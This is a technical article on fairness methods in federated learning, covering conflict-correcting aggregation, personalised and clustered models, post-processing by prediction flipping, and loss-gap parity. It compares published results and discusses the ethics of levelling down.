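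Irshaid, Varam and AlHajri (2026), in *FedPCD*, make a smaller change. Their method starts with FedAvg's own direction, $g_0$, also rescaled to length 1, and solves

$$\min_d \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert d - g_0\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_k \cdot d \ge \tau \text{ for every client } k.$$

The threshold $\tau$ is a small positive number such as 0.02. If FedAvg's direction already meets the conditions, FedPCD uses it unchanged. Otherwise, FedPCD finds the nearest direction that meets them and scales the update to the length of FedAvg's.

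Suppose two clients train a model with two parameters. One client has 80 per cent of the data and the update (1, 0), and the other has 20 per cent and the update (−0.6, 0.8). The table shows each client's progress as the product $u_k \cdot g$, so a negative number means harm to that client.

| Method | Server's update | Progress for large client | Progress for small client |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | (0.68, 0.16) | 0.68 | −0.28 |
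| CRAFT | (0.80, 0.85) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| FedPCD, $\tau = 0.02$ | (0.55, 0.43) | 0.55 | 0.02 |

FedAvg harms the small client. CRAFT gives each client progress in proportion to its data, and FedPCD does just enough to avoid harming the small one. (CRAFT's figures are larger partly because its update is longer, which the server can adjust with its learning rate.)

A client that doesn't take part in a round sends no update that FedPCD can use to protect it, so the method also applies its conditions to the most recent update of every client seen in the last ten rounds. If 5 of 100 clients take part in each round, this protects about 43 clients on average. The stored updates may be out of date, because the model has changed since the clients calculated them.

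In Wang and colleagues' tests, CRAFT helped clients across the whole range. Their CIFAR-10 setup had 1,000 clients, with 100 taking part in each round, and a skew parameter of 0.1.

| Data | Method | Average (%) | Worst tenth (%) | Best tenth (%) | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | FedAvg | 57.0 | 30.5 | 77.6 | 47.1 |
| FEMNIST | CRAFT | 70.6 | 47.4 | 87.8 | 40.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | 35.6 | 1.5 | 72.7 | 71.2 |
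| CIFAR-10 | CRAFT | 80.6 | 47.9 | 100 | 52.1 |

With CRAFT, the worst tenth of clients gained 17 points of accuracy on FEMNIST and 46 on CIFAR-10. On the doctorate split, by contrast, half of AFL's narrowing of the gap came from losses in the larger community. The gaps that remain with CRAFT are still very large, and part of the gain comes from better training in general. On FEMNIST, FedAvgM alone achieved about 60 per cent of CRAFT's improvement for the worst tenth.

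Solving the problem layer by layer greatly improves CRAFT's accuracy when many clients take part. With 100 CIFAR-10 clients per round, the full method averaged 80.6 per cent accuracy, but treating the network as a single block reduced this to 46.2 per cent. Leaving out only the previous round's direction reduced it to 69.8 per cent. With ten clients per round, the full method reached only 41.7 per cent, compared with 26.0 per cent for FedAvg.

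Irshaid and colleagues compared FedPCD with ten other methods on three image datasets, using 100 clients. The table shows accuracy for the worst tenth of clients in the most uneven split, with a skew parameter of 0.01 and ten clients per round. FedLF, an earlier method, also works layer by layer to find a direction that helps all clients.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Fashion-MNIST (10 classes) |
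|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 29.9 | 0.8 | 30.5 |
| AFL | 22.2 | 0.2 | 44.7 |
| q-FFL | 30.2 | 0.5 | 29.1 |
| FedLF | 56.9 | 1.1 | 65.7 |
| CRAFT | 48.8 | 6.3 | 51.2 |
| FedPCD | 58.0 | 7.3 | 63.2 |

FedPCD had the highest worst-tenth accuracy in 17 of the 18 combinations of dataset, skew and participation; the exception was Fashion-MNIST in this table. FedPCD also had the highest average accuracy in all 18, and it reached FedAvg's final accuracy in 10 to 44 per cent of the rounds.

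FedPCD's lead over the next-best method is less certain, partly because its figures are the best of six values of $\tau$. With $\tau$ fixed at 0.02, its CIFAR-10 result in the table would be 56.7 per cent, just below FedLF's. Rankings also differ between studies. FedLF did well here, but in Wang and colleagues' tests on FEMNIST its worst-tenth accuracy was only 17.7 per cent, far below FedAvg's 30.5. The evidence that correcting conflicts can help badly served clients is much stronger than the evidence for any particular method.

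On CIFAR-100, ranking methods by how little accuracy varies between clients favours the least accurate one. The standard deviation between clients was about 11.8 percentage points for FedPCD, 9.9 for FedAvg and 7.1 for AFL. AFL's accuracies are the most uniform because they average only 7.7 per cent.

At this level of skew, even the best method produces a model that is wrong more than 92 per cent of the time for the worst-served tenth of CIFAR-100 clients. With milder skew ($\alpha = 1$), FedPCD reached 27.7 per cent accuracy for the worst tenth, so the difficulty of the images explains only part of the low accuracy.

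Correcting conflicts also has a mathematical limit. If two clients' updates are exact opposites, no update can help both. Wang and colleagues point out that this is very unlikely in a network with millions of parameters, but nearly opposite updates are also a problem. Suppose the small client's update in the earlier example were (−0.995, 0.1). To meet its targets, CRAFT would need the update (0.80, 9.96), which moves the second parameter almost ten units to give the small client progress of 0.2. Progress is guaranteed only for small steps, so in practice the server would have to shrink this update drastically.

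Irshaid and colleagues prove that FedPCD brings every client to a point where a small step can't reduce its own loss. The proof assumes that every client participates in every round and that the server's update agrees with each client's update to at least a minimum degree throughout training. They acknowledge that clients with very different data may have no such point in common. The two hospitals whose radiologists label the same shadow differently are an example.

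### Separate models for clients or clusters

A single shared model can be less accurate than a rule that always predicts each client's most common class. With ten classes and a skew parameter of 0.01, that class makes up more than 90 per cent of a client's images on average, so the rule would usually be right more often than FedPCD's shared model, which averaged about 75 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. With 100 classes, the share is at least half, while FedPCD averaged about 24 per cent. The rule would be useless for images of any other class, but it shows how much accuracy a model can gain by using information about which client the data comes from.

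On the doctorate split, which is a more realistic comparison, separate models for the two communities left the same gap as AFL did in Mohri and colleagues' experiment, but neither community had lower accuracy than with the ordinary shared model. Separate models can therefore narrow the gap without the drop in accuracy that minimax training caused, provided the community is known when the model makes a prediction.

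Fully separate models give up the benefits of federation, which were largest for small hospitals. Personalised methods try to keep some of them. Mohri and colleagues suggest averaging the predictions of a shared model and a local one, with a different mix for each client. Ditto, a method from 2021 that Wang and colleagues describe, trains a personal model for each client but penalises it for moving away from the shared model. In symbols, client $k$ finds the parameters $v_k$ that solve

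$$\min_{v_k} F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v_k - w\rVert^2,$$

where $w$ is the shared model and $\lambda$ now stands for the strength of the penalty. In the earlier example of unequal participation, one client's loss was lowest at $x = 0$ and the other's at $x = 100$. If the shared model is at 50, Ditto with $\lambda = 1$ gives them personal models at 25 and 75. With $\lambda = 0$ each gets its own best value, and with a very large $\lambda$ both stay near 50. A client with few examples needs a larger $\lambda$, because its own best value is partly chance.

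In Irshaid and colleagues' comparison, Ditto's results are almost the same as FedAvg's everywhere and identical on some Fashion-MNIST splits. They probably tested Ditto's shared model rather than the personal ones, so we can't tell from these figures whether personal models narrow the gap. Wang and colleagues replaced Ditto's averaging step with CRAFT. Average accuracy rose by 6 per cent of its previous value on CIFAR-10 and 32 per cent on CIFAR-100, so better shared training can help personal models too.

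Giving each client a personal model doesn't guarantee similar accuracies. FedBABU, which fine-tunes a copy of the shared model for each client, had large accuracy gaps between clients despite its high average accuracy. Fine-tuning is harder for a client with few examples or many classes than for one with plenty of examples of only two classes.

Clustering is a compromise in which similar clients share a model. It's often unclear which clients are similar, and the server can't inspect their data. FACADE, Biswas and colleagues' method for networks without a server, lets clients find their own clusters. It divides the model into a core, which all clients share, and several alternative heads, the final layers that turn the core's output into a prediction. In each round, a client tests all the heads on its own data and trains the one with the lowest loss. It then averages its core with every core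 it receives, but averages each head only with versions from clients that chose that head.

In the earlier test with clusters of 30 and 2 clients, FACADE served the small cluster better than any other method. The two clients could still learn general features from the other 30 through the shared core.

Dehghanpour and colleagues cluster clients by their classifier heads. A head contains information about its client's labels, since a client with hardly any dog images learns to predict "dog" rarely. The accuracy gap between the best and worst clients was about a quarter as large as with FedBABU, but the clients in their tests differed mainly in their labels, which suits the method. Two hospitals with the same mix of diagnoses but different scanners might have similar heads, and grouping them could leave the conflict between their images unresolved.

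If the designer allows too few clusters, the method may merge a small community with a larger one, leaving its members in the minority again. If there are too many, each model has little data. In FACADE, clients can also choose the wrong head early in training. The head that most clients choose improves fastest, so it may have the lowest loss even for a small community that a specialised head would eventually serve better.

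Even a correct cluster may be too small to train a good model. The smallest Brazilian hospital, for example, gained a great deal by joining the others. Doctorate holders did better with a model of their own, but that was a simple model with few parameters. Clustering works best when each client belongs to one community. If every hospital treats patients of all ages, grouping hospitals won't give patients over 70 a model of their own.

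## Can a finished model be adjusted until accuracies are equal?

Post-processing changes some of a trained model's predictions without changing the model itself. Duan and colleagues designed their method, post-FFL, to give every community the same accuracy and both protected groups the same true positive rate. It comes close to both, but mostly by making predictions worse for the better-served communities.

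The approach goes back to Hardt and colleagues, who removed differences between groups by changing some of a finished model's yes-or-no predictions at random. This requires only the prediction and the person's group, so it works with any kind of model. Duan and colleagues extended it to communities in federated learning.

### How post-FFL works

1. The communities train a global model with ordinary FedAvg.
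2. Each community runs the finished model on its own data. It counts true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, separately for people inside and outside the protected group, and sends these eight numbers to the server as shares of its population.
3. The server calculates four probabilities for each community, one for each combination of prediction ("yes" or "no") and group. Each is the probability of keeping the model's prediction.
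4. When a new person arrives, the community looks up the probability that applies and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is no higher than the probability, the prediction stands. Otherwise the community flips it.

Suppose a clinic's probability for women with a "yes" prediction is 0.9. A draw of 0.35 leaves a woman's "yes" as it is, and a draw of 0.96 changes it to "no". (One formal statement of this rule in the paper swaps the "yes" and "no" cases, but the algorithm has them the right way round.)

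The third step is a linear program, a search for the best values of some unknowns when the goal and all the conditions are weighted sums. Take everyone in community $c$ who belongs to group $g$ and gets prediction $j$. Let $r_{cgj}$ be the share of the community's people who are in this category and for whom the model is right, and $w_{cgj}$ the share for whom it is wrong. If the community keeps these predictions with probability $z_{cgj}$, its accuracy becomes

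$$a_c = \sum_{g,j} \big[ r_{cgj}\, z_{cgj} + w_{cgj}\,(1 - z_{cgj}) \big].$$

Flipping a prediction reverses whether it is correct, so $w_{cgj}$ is paired with $1-z_{cgj}$. The true positive rates are weighted sums of the same probabilities. The server chooses the probabilities that maximize overall accuracy while keeping accuracy equal across all communities and true positive rates equal for both groups. With seven communities, there are 28 probabilities, and standard software can find them almost instantly.

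The skin-image task has seven diagnoses, so flipping a prediction between two labels isn't enough. For each group in each community, the server calculates the probability of changing each predicted diagnosis to each of the others.

### Why an exactly fair solution always exists

Duan and colleagues prove that the linear program always has a solution. We can see this by setting every probability to one half, so that each person gets a random "yes" or "no", whatever the model predicted. Accuracy is then 50 per cent in every community and the true positive rate is 50 per cent in both groups, which meets all the conditions exactly.

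Predicting by coin flip gives every community the same expected accuracy, whatever its mix of healthy and ill people, but not every useless predictor does. Hardt and colleagues note that giving everyone the same answer satisfies equalized odds, yet it can leave accuracies unequal. If a model predicts that nobody is ill, its accuracy in each community equals the share of healthy people there, which can vary.

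The proof therefore guarantees a fair solution but not a useful one, because the solution may be unable to do much better than a coin flip, depending on the model's original errors.

### Why flipping usually can't help

The formula for a community's accuracy can also be written as

$$a_c = a_c^{\text{original}} - \sum_{g,j} (r_{cgj} - w_{cgj})(1 - z_{cgj}).$$

If the model is right more often than wrong in a category, $r_{cgj} - w_{cgj}$ is positive, so any flipping there lowers the community's accuracy. If this is true of every category in every community, flipping can't raise any community's accuracy. It can then make accuracies equal only by bringing every community down to the level of the worst-served one, or lower.

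Suppose two communities have accuracies of 0.80 and 0.92. The first keeps all its predictions. If the second keeps each prediction with the same probability $z$, equal accuracy requires

$$0.92z + 0.08(1-z) = 0.80,$$

which gives $z = 0.72/0.84 \approx 0.857$. Out of 1,000 people in the better-served community, about 143 get a flipped prediction. For 131 of them the model was right and the new prediction is wrong, and for the other 11 or so it's the reverse. That community makes 120 more mistakes, the other makes exactly as many as before, and AD falls from 0.12 to zero.

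If no community's accuracy can rise, making accuracies equal leaves every community at or below the worst community's current accuracy, so the average must fall by at least the difference between the current average and the worst. This minimum loss is small when most people belong to communities with accuracies close to the lowest, and larger when the worst-served community is small.

The exception is a category in which the model is wrong more often than right. In the earlier X-ray example, the model predicts pneumonia for a faint shadow, but radiologists at the smaller hospital give that label in only 20 per cent of such cases. If these were the hospital's only "yes" predictions, flipping them would raise accuracy for those patients from 20 to 80 per cent. With several possible diagnoses, the exception is a predicted diagnosis that is not the most common true diagnosis among the people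 who receive it.

### What it achieved in tests

Duan and colleagues tested the strictest version of post-FFL, with no tolerance for either gap, on their three main datasets. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Data | EOD | AD | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (doctorate split) | 0.10 → 0.02 | 0.14 → 0.03 | 0.85 → 0.75 |
| Diabetes patients | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.09 → 0.03 | 0.83 → 0.82 |
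| Skin images | 0.08 → 0.01 | 0.33 → 0.08 | 0.74 → 0.58 |

The method greatly reduced both gaps on all three datasets, which neither q-FedAvg nor FairFed did in the earlier comparison. It lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on the diabetes data, but by 10 points on Adult and 16 on the skin images.

The small drop in average accuracy for the diabetes patients suggests that most of them were already in communities with accuracies near the bottom of the range. The communities with much higher accuracy must have been fairly small, so making their predictions worse hardly affected the average.

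Duan and colleagues also adjusted models for the three ways of dividing the data described earlier. If the argument about flipping is right, the average accuracy after adjustment should be close to the worst community's accuracy before adjustment.

| Data | Division | Average before | Worst community before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Same mix everywhere | 0.817 | 0.808 | 0.799 |
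| Adult | Separated by sex | 0.855 | 0.784 | 0.745 |
| Adult | Sex and income both uneven | 0.875 | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| Skin images | Same mix everywhere | 0.695 | 0.680 | 0.688 |
| Skin images | Separated by age | 0.675 | 0.270 | 0.330 |
| Skin images | Age and diagnosis both uneven | 0.681 | 0.500 | 0.509 |

The two figures are within one percentage point of each other in four of the six cases. They differ by more in the other two, where the communities are most separated.

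When men and women formed separate communities, accuracy fell in both, from 0.929 to 0.751 in the better-served community and from 0.784 to 0.745 in the worse-served one. Equal accuracy alone would have let the worse-served community stay at 0.784. The drop below 0.784 comes from also requiring equal true positive rates, which differed by 0.320 between men and women. Random flipping is a wasteful way to close such a gap. It has to change randomly chosen "low income" predictions to find more high earners in one group, though most of those predictions are right, and discard "high income" predictions in the other group, many of which are also right.

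Duan and colleagues adjusted six versions of this model, which differed in how the clients trained between averages. Every adjustment lowered accuracy for both communities, by 4 to 13 points for the worse-served one and 17 to 26 points for the better-served one. The worse-served community lost the most accuracy in the two versions with the highest EODs.

In three of the six, both communities ended up with accuracies between 0.66 and 0.69. Predicting a low income for everyone would be at least as accurate for both communities, since it is right for about 69 per cent of men and 89 per cent of women. This would give an EOD of zero but a large AD.

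On the skin images split by age, accuracy after adjustment was higher than the worst community's original accuracy, because changing some diagnoses helped that community.

| Community | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.865 | 0.344 |
| 2 | 0.932 | 0.317 |
| 3 | 0.637 | 0.318 |
| 4 | 0.447 | 0.346 |
| 5 | 0.270 | 0.334 |

AD fell from 0.662 to 0.029. The fifth community's accuracy rose six points, though some of that may be chance, since there were at most about 400 test images. The second community's accuracy fell more than 61 points, and the adjusted model is wrong about two thirds of the time for every community. The next section discusses the ethical question of whether this kind of equality is worth having.

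The doctorate split may be another partial exception. In one run, FedAvg had an average accuracy of 0.854 and an AD of 0.124, which implies an accuracy of about 0.73 for doctorate holders if they were the community with lower accuracy. If adjustment had not helped them, equalizing the accuracies would have lowered the average to about 0.73. It fell only to 0.780, so their accuracy after adjustment must have been about 0.77 or higher. A likely reason is that a model trained almost entirely on other people predicts low incomes for too many doctorate holders, so flipping some of those predictions helps. But the test set has so few doctorate holders that a rise of four points means only three or four more correct predictions.

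### Accepting a smaller gap

The linear program can also use the relaxed version of community fairness, in which a tolerance of $\delta$ allows two communities' accuracies to differ by up to $2\delta$. In the example with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.92, a tolerance of 0.02 would mean the better-served community's accuracy had to fall only to 0.84, so it would keep about 90 per cent of its predictions instead of 86 per cent.

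The table shows single runs that used different tolerances for community fairness and set none for the EOD. Some of the FedAvg and Diabetes figures come from Duan and colleagues' earlier manuscript of the same paper.

| Data | Tolerance $\delta$ | AD | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | FedAvg, unadjusted | 0.124 | 0.854 |
| | 0.04 | 0.091 | 0.841 |
| | 0.02 | 0.053 | 0.804 |
| | 0 | 0.012 | 0.780 |
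| Diabetes patients | FedAvg, unadjusted | 0.083 | 0.833 |
| | 0.04 | 0.080 | 0.831 |
| | 0.02 | 0.067 | 0.830 |
| | 0 | 0.021 | 0.812 |
| Skin images | FedAvg, unadjusted | 0.311 | 0.769 |
| | 0.10 | 0.242 | 0.736 |
| | 0.05 | 0.176 | 0.687 |
| | 0 | 0.089 | 0.623 |

A loose tolerance avoids most of the accuracy loss but leaves most of the accuracy gap between communities. On Adult, a tolerance of 0.04 lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points, reduced the AD by about a quarter, and reduced the EOD from 0.106 to 0.001. Most of the accuracy lost at the strictest setting on this split therefore comes from equalising accuracy between the communities, not from equalising true positive rates between men and women.

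In all but one of the adjusted cases, the measured AD was larger than the tolerance should allow. On the skin images, a tolerance of 0.05 permits a gap of 0.10, but the gap was 0.176. One reason is that the server calculates the probabilities from training data. A model usually makes fewer mistakes on those examples than on new ones, and the difference can be greater for some communities than for others. Small communities add to the problem. The training data include only about 250 doctorate holders, and the method divides them into eight categories. Chance in the test results also widens the measured gap.

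The server already has the error counts, so it can estimate the loss in accuracy before anyone uses the adjusted predictions. For the strictest setting, it predicted losses of 7.4 points on Adult and 2.2 on the diabetes data, which matched the test results. On the skin images, it predicted 13.1 points and the actual loss was 14.6. A hospital network could use such an estimate to decide whether equal accuracy is worth the loss or whether to improve the model first.

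### The cost of fairness between protected groups

Duan and colleagues developed the approach further in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, but only for group fairness. They measured the gap between protected groups globally and locally, averaging the local gap over the clients. They did not report AD, so their results don't show what would be lost by making accuracy equal across communities.

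The newer method also solves a linear program, but this one finds the true positive rate that each group at each client should have. For each prediction, the client then keeps the model's answer with a certain probability and otherwise gives a fixed answer regardless of the person's data.

| Data and measure | Local disparity | Global disparity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, demographic parity by sex | 0.287 → 0.039 | 0.226 → 0.003 | 84.5 → 81.0 |
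| Public health insurance, equal opportunity by race | 0.103 → 0.041 | 0.062 → 0.001 | 77.8 → 76.4 |
| Skin images, equalized odds by sex | 0.421 → 0.113 | 0.198 → 0.056 | 75.4 → 69.4 |

Each row uses a different fairness measure, so the accuracy losses aren't directly comparable. On the skin images, grouped into four diagnostic classes for this test, removing only the global disparity lowered accuracy by about half a point, while removing both the global and local disparities lowered it by six points. On the insurance data, with 50 US states as clients, correcting only the global disparity increased the local disparity from 0.103 to 0.163.

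Reducing the disparities lowered accuracy more when the clients' populations differed more. Duan and colleagues varied the share of women in the skin-image communities and reduced both disparities from 0.3 to 0.05. Accuracy fell by 5.5 per cent of its original value when every community was 40 per cent women, and by 8.1 per cent when the shares ranged from 10 to 90 per cent.

They present their framework as a way to find the minimum accuracy lost for a given level of fairness. But the linear program includes only mixtures of the model's own prediction and fixed answers, because calculating every achievable combination of true positive rates takes too long when there are many classes. The true minimum may therefore be lower.

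Like post-FFL, this method requires clients to send statistics about their patients, so Duan and colleagues also tested adding random noise to those statistics first. At the strongest privacy setting, the adjustment still reduced local disparity on Adult to 0.076 and global disparity to 0.072, compared with 0.019 and 0.015 without noise. Accuracy stayed between 81 and 82 per cent, so less exact statistics make the method correct less of the disparity but don't necessarily lead to more mistakes.

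### Random decisions about individuals

With post-FFL, two patients with identical records at the same clinic can get different predictions because of a random draw. The same patient might also get different predictions if the clinic runs the model twice. The clinic could prevent that by making one draw per patient and storing it, but that draw would still be arbitrary.

A random draw gives everyone in the same category the same chance, which is a reasonable defence of a lottery for a scarce resource, where somebody has to go without. It is a much weaker defence of changing diagnoses at random, even though the model's ordinary mistakes also fall on people who did nothing to deserve them. In the example with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.92, the clinic replaces predictions that it knows to be right 92 per cent of the time, and no patient elsewhere benefits.

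The adjustment also depends on hiding the original predictions from the people who use the model. A doctor at the better-served clinic who could see both the original and adjusted predictions would make fewer mistakes by following the original ones. If all the doctors there did so, the accuracy gap would return.

### Using a person's group to make the prediction

Post-FFL needs to know each person's protected group as well as their community. Two patients with the same records but different sexes can have different chances of having their predictions flipped. Many people would regard this as discrimination, and in areas such as lending or hiring it may be illegal.

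Hardt and colleagues argue that ignoring the protected attribute doesn't prevent discrimination, because other information often reveals that attribute. Their method uses the attribute to correct a difference the model has already produced. Their argument is a good reply to the claim that a model is fair as long as it never receives a person's sex or race, but it doesn't settle whether a hospital may treat two patients differently when they differ only in sex or race.

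Community fairness alone doesn't require the protected attribute. A community's accuracy depends on how many predictions are right, whichever group they concern, so each community would need only two probabilities, one for "yes" and one for "no". If each community is a clinic, the clinic already knows which probabilities to use. If the communities are age bands or ethnic groups, using the method still requires knowing which one a person belongs to.

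Another option is to keep information about protected groups away from the server. Zhou and Goel, in *Fairness Is Not Universal*, let each client calculate its own random flips after ordinary FedAvg training. Clients can then choose different definitions of fairness or make no adjustment. In tests with four clients on census, criminal-justice, heart-recording and chest X-ray data, the method reduced gaps between groups more reliably than FairFed did, but it often left substantial gaps and often reduced accuracy significantly.

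Clinics that each adjust the model separately can't equalise their accuracies unless they share some information. A clinic with an accuracy of 0.92 doesn't know whether it is the best-served or worst-served until it learns the others' results.

### Moving the cut-off instead of flipping

Most models produce a score, such as a 70 per cent probability of illness, and then predict "yes" if the score is above a cut-off, such as 50 per cent. Post-FFL uses only the yes-or-no prediction, so it does not distinguish a patient with a score of 51 per cent from one with 99 per cent. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that using scores could give better results. Hardt and colleagues had already shown that using a different cut-off for each group can achieve equal opportunity without randomness.

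*LoGoFair* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to federated learning. The clients first correct the finished model's scores to match actual frequencies more closely. They then work with the server to find adjustments that reduce gaps between groups, both overall and within each client. The result is a fixed rule with, in effect, a separate cut-off for each group at each client. The rule still requires the person's group at prediction time, but it gives the same answer to any two people who share a client, group and score.

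In tests with five clients that had very different mixes of groups, accuracy fell slightly. The gap here is the largest difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions at any one client.

| Data | Largest local gap | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.192 → 0.049 | 83.8 → 82.1 |
| ENEM (a Brazilian school examination) | 0.203 → 0.028 | 72.7 → 71.1 |
| CelebA | 0.131 → 0.031 | 89.3 → 87.1 |

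These results concern group fairness, and the advantage doesn't fully carry over to AD. Moving a cut-off trades one kind of mistake for another, which helps change how often each group gets a "yes". The model is least certain near the cut-off, so changing predictions there lowers accuracy only slightly. When men and women formed separate communities, cut-offs would probably have equalized true positive rates with much less loss of accuracy than random flipping did.

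Lowering a better-served community's accuracy from 0.92 to 0.80 adds 120 mistakes per 1,000 people, whatever method we use. Random flipping does this by changing 143 predictions. Moving the cut-off on the model's scores avoids choosing people at random, but it applies a deliberately bad rule and could require more changes. If the model is right 60 per cent of the time for people near the cut-off, changing 100 of their predictions creates 60 mistakes and corrects 40, a net increase of 20, so adding 120 mistakes would take 600 changes.

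Scores can help most in the worse-served community. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 patients have scores between 0.4 and 0.5, and 65 of them are ill. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model predicts that all 100 are healthy and is correct for 35 of them. Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 makes it correct for 65, which raises the community's accuracy by three percentage points. Random flipping can't single out these 100 patients, so it wouldn't achieve this gain if most of the community's other "no" predictions were right.

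This gain is possible only if the scores are wrong for that community in a consistent way. Once each community has the cut-off that gives it the highest accuracy, closing the rest of the gap without making anyone worse off takes a better model or more informative data.

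## Should accuracy be equal when some communities are harder to predict?

Suppose one hospital has modern scanners and another has old ones that produce blurred images. Even the best possible model would make more mistakes at the second hospital, so the two hospitals can have equal accuracy only if the model makes extra mistakes at the first.

Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026), in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, express this objection as an inequality. Let $F_k^*$ be the lowest loss that any model of the chosen type can reach on community $k$'s data. If a model $w$ gives every community the same loss $c$, then

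$$c = F_k(w) \ge F_k^* \quad \text{for every } k, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c \ge \max_k F_k^*.$$

If every community has the same loss, that loss can't be lower than the lowest loss possible for the hardest community to predict. If the lowest losses three hospitals could reach were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, equal loss would mean at least 0.6 for all of them. Likewise, equal accuracy can't be higher than the best accuracy possible for the hardest community.

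Erraji and colleagues illustrate the problem with three artificial clients. Each client's data points come from two overlapping clouds, which the model must tell apart. The clouds are far apart for the first client and almost on top of each other for the third. The distances between the clouds limit accuracy to about 99.8, 76 and 56 per cent for the three clients respectively. A model with equal accuracy for all three would therefore be wrong at least 44 per cent of the time for the first client. Training with either AFL (a form of minimax training) or q-FFL raised the first client's loss to match the third's.

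Equal loss can do less harm than equal accuracy here. The third client's loss can't go below about 0.68, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 51 per cent. A model could be that unsure about the first client's points and still classify nearly all of them correctly, but to equalise accuracy it would have to misclassify more of them.

### Equal loss gaps

Erraji and colleagues propose comparing each client with its own best result. A client's loss gap is

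$$r_k(w) = F_k(w) - F_k^*.$$

Loss parity requires the losses $F_k$ to be equal, and loss-gap parity requires the gaps $r_k$ to be equal. If two clients' lowest possible losses are 0.1 and 0.6, a model with losses of 0.2 and 0.7 satisfies loss-gap parity but not loss parity. When all clients have the same lowest possible loss, the two requirements are identical.

Their method, EAGLE, adds a penalty to the average loss:

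$$\min_w \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} F_k(w) + \frac{\lambda}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k}\sum_{k' \ne k}\big(r_k(w)-r_{k'}(w)\big)^2.$$

The second term is $\lambda$ times the average squared difference between two clients' loss gaps, which is twice their variance. The designer chooses $\lambda$, and $\lambda = 0$ is ordinary training with equal weights. Training works as follows:

1. Before federated training, each client trains a local model until its training loss stops falling. The local model's loss on validation data, which the client kept out of training, serves as the estimate of $F_k^*$.
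2. In each round, each client measures the global model's loss, subtracts its estimate and sends the resulting loss gap to the server.
3. The server gives each client the weight

$$\omega_k = 1 + \frac{4\lambda}{K-1}\sum_{k' \ne k}(r_k - r_{k'}).$$

4. In the next round, each client multiplies its training steps by its weight, and the server averages the models.

Suppose the lowest possible losses for two clients are 0.1 and 0.6, and the global model's losses on them are 0.3 and 0.7. AFL and q-FFL would give more weight to the second client because its loss is higher. EAGLE gives more weight to the first because its loss is 0.2 above its minimum, while the second's is only 0.1 above. With $\lambda = 1$, EAGLE's weights are 1.4 for the first client and 0.6 for the second.

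With $\lambda = 3$, the two clients' weights are 2.2 and −0.2. The negative weight reverses the second client's training steps, so the client trains the model to do worse on its own data. Erraji and colleagues rescale the weights to keep training stable, but rescaling preserves their signs, so a large penalty can still have this effect.

### How EAGLE performed

Erraji and colleagues tested EAGLE on two image datasets. For EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, they used a linear model and ten clients with a skew parameter of 0.1. For DirtyMNIST, which mixes clear digits with ambiguous ones, they used a small neural network and five clients with different shares of ambiguous images. A negative loss gap in the table means the global model did better than the client's own local model on the validation data.

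| Data | Method | Largest loss gap | Smallest loss gap | Variance of gaps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | FedAvg | 0.106 | −0.459 | 0.033 | 0.692 |
| EMNIST | EAGLE, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.073 | −0.381 | 0.020 | 0.687 |
| EMNIST | EAGLE, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.203 | −0.245 | 0.020 | 0.650 |
| DirtyMNIST | FedAvg | −0.083 | −0.877 | 0.081 | 0.889 |
| DirtyMNIST | EAGLE, $\lambda = 0.3$ | −0.099 | −0.896 | 0.086 | 0.897 |
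| DirtyMNIST | EAGLE, $\lambda = 1$ | −0.002 | −0.506 | 0.034 | 0.843 |
| DirtyMNIST | EAGLE, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.434 | 0.249 | 0.006 | 0.814 |

On EMNIST, a penalty of 1 reduced the variance by more than a third and accuracy by only half a percentage point. The difference between the largest and smallest loss gaps shrank by 0.111, but 0.078 of that came from worse results for the client with the smallest gap. The margins of error are also large (0.021 for FedAvg's variance and 0.013 for EAGLE's, over four repetitions). EAGLE did better with a neural network on the same data, reducing the variance from 0.047 to 0.013 and the largest loss gap from 0.294 to 0.063 without reducing accuracy.

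Loss-gap parity can also make clients more equal by making them all worse off. On DirtyMNIST, every client did better with FedAvg than with its own local model. A penalty of 5 almost eliminated the variance between clients, but every client then did worse than with its local model. Erraji and colleagues acknowledge that too large a penalty has this effect.

They also write that EAGLE improves loss-gap parity on DirtyMNIST and gives the best result for the worst-served client. Both statements are true, but none of the seven penalties they tried improved both measures. A penalty of 0.3 gave the worst-served client its best result but didn't reduce the variance. Penalties of 0.7 and above reduced the variance, but the worst-served client did worse than with FedAvg.

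### When is levelling down acceptable?

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives an example of levelling down in cancer screening. A model underestimates Black patients' risk of lung cancer, so the developers change its least certain "low risk" predictions for them to "high risk". This finds more cancers but causes more false alarms. When further changes would cause too many false alarms, the developers can still narrow the gap between the groups by changing some white patients' predictions from "high risk" to "low risk", but this leaves more cancers undiagnosed without helping any Black patients.

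Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that this happens because researchers measure fairness only as a gap between groups. Methods then search for the most accurate model with a small gap, and the changes that reduce accuracy least are usually to uncertain predictions in both groups. A strict egalitarian, who thinks equality is good in itself even if it benefits nobody, would accept the result. Few philosophers hold that view. Most who value equality also value people's welfare, so they can reject a change that makes some people worse off and nobody better off.

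Not every loss for a well-served community is levelling down in this sense. Minimax training, for example, lowered accuracy for people without doctorates but raised it for doctorate holders. That gain may still not have been worth the loss. Flipping correct predictions in a finished model, however, usually benefits no community.

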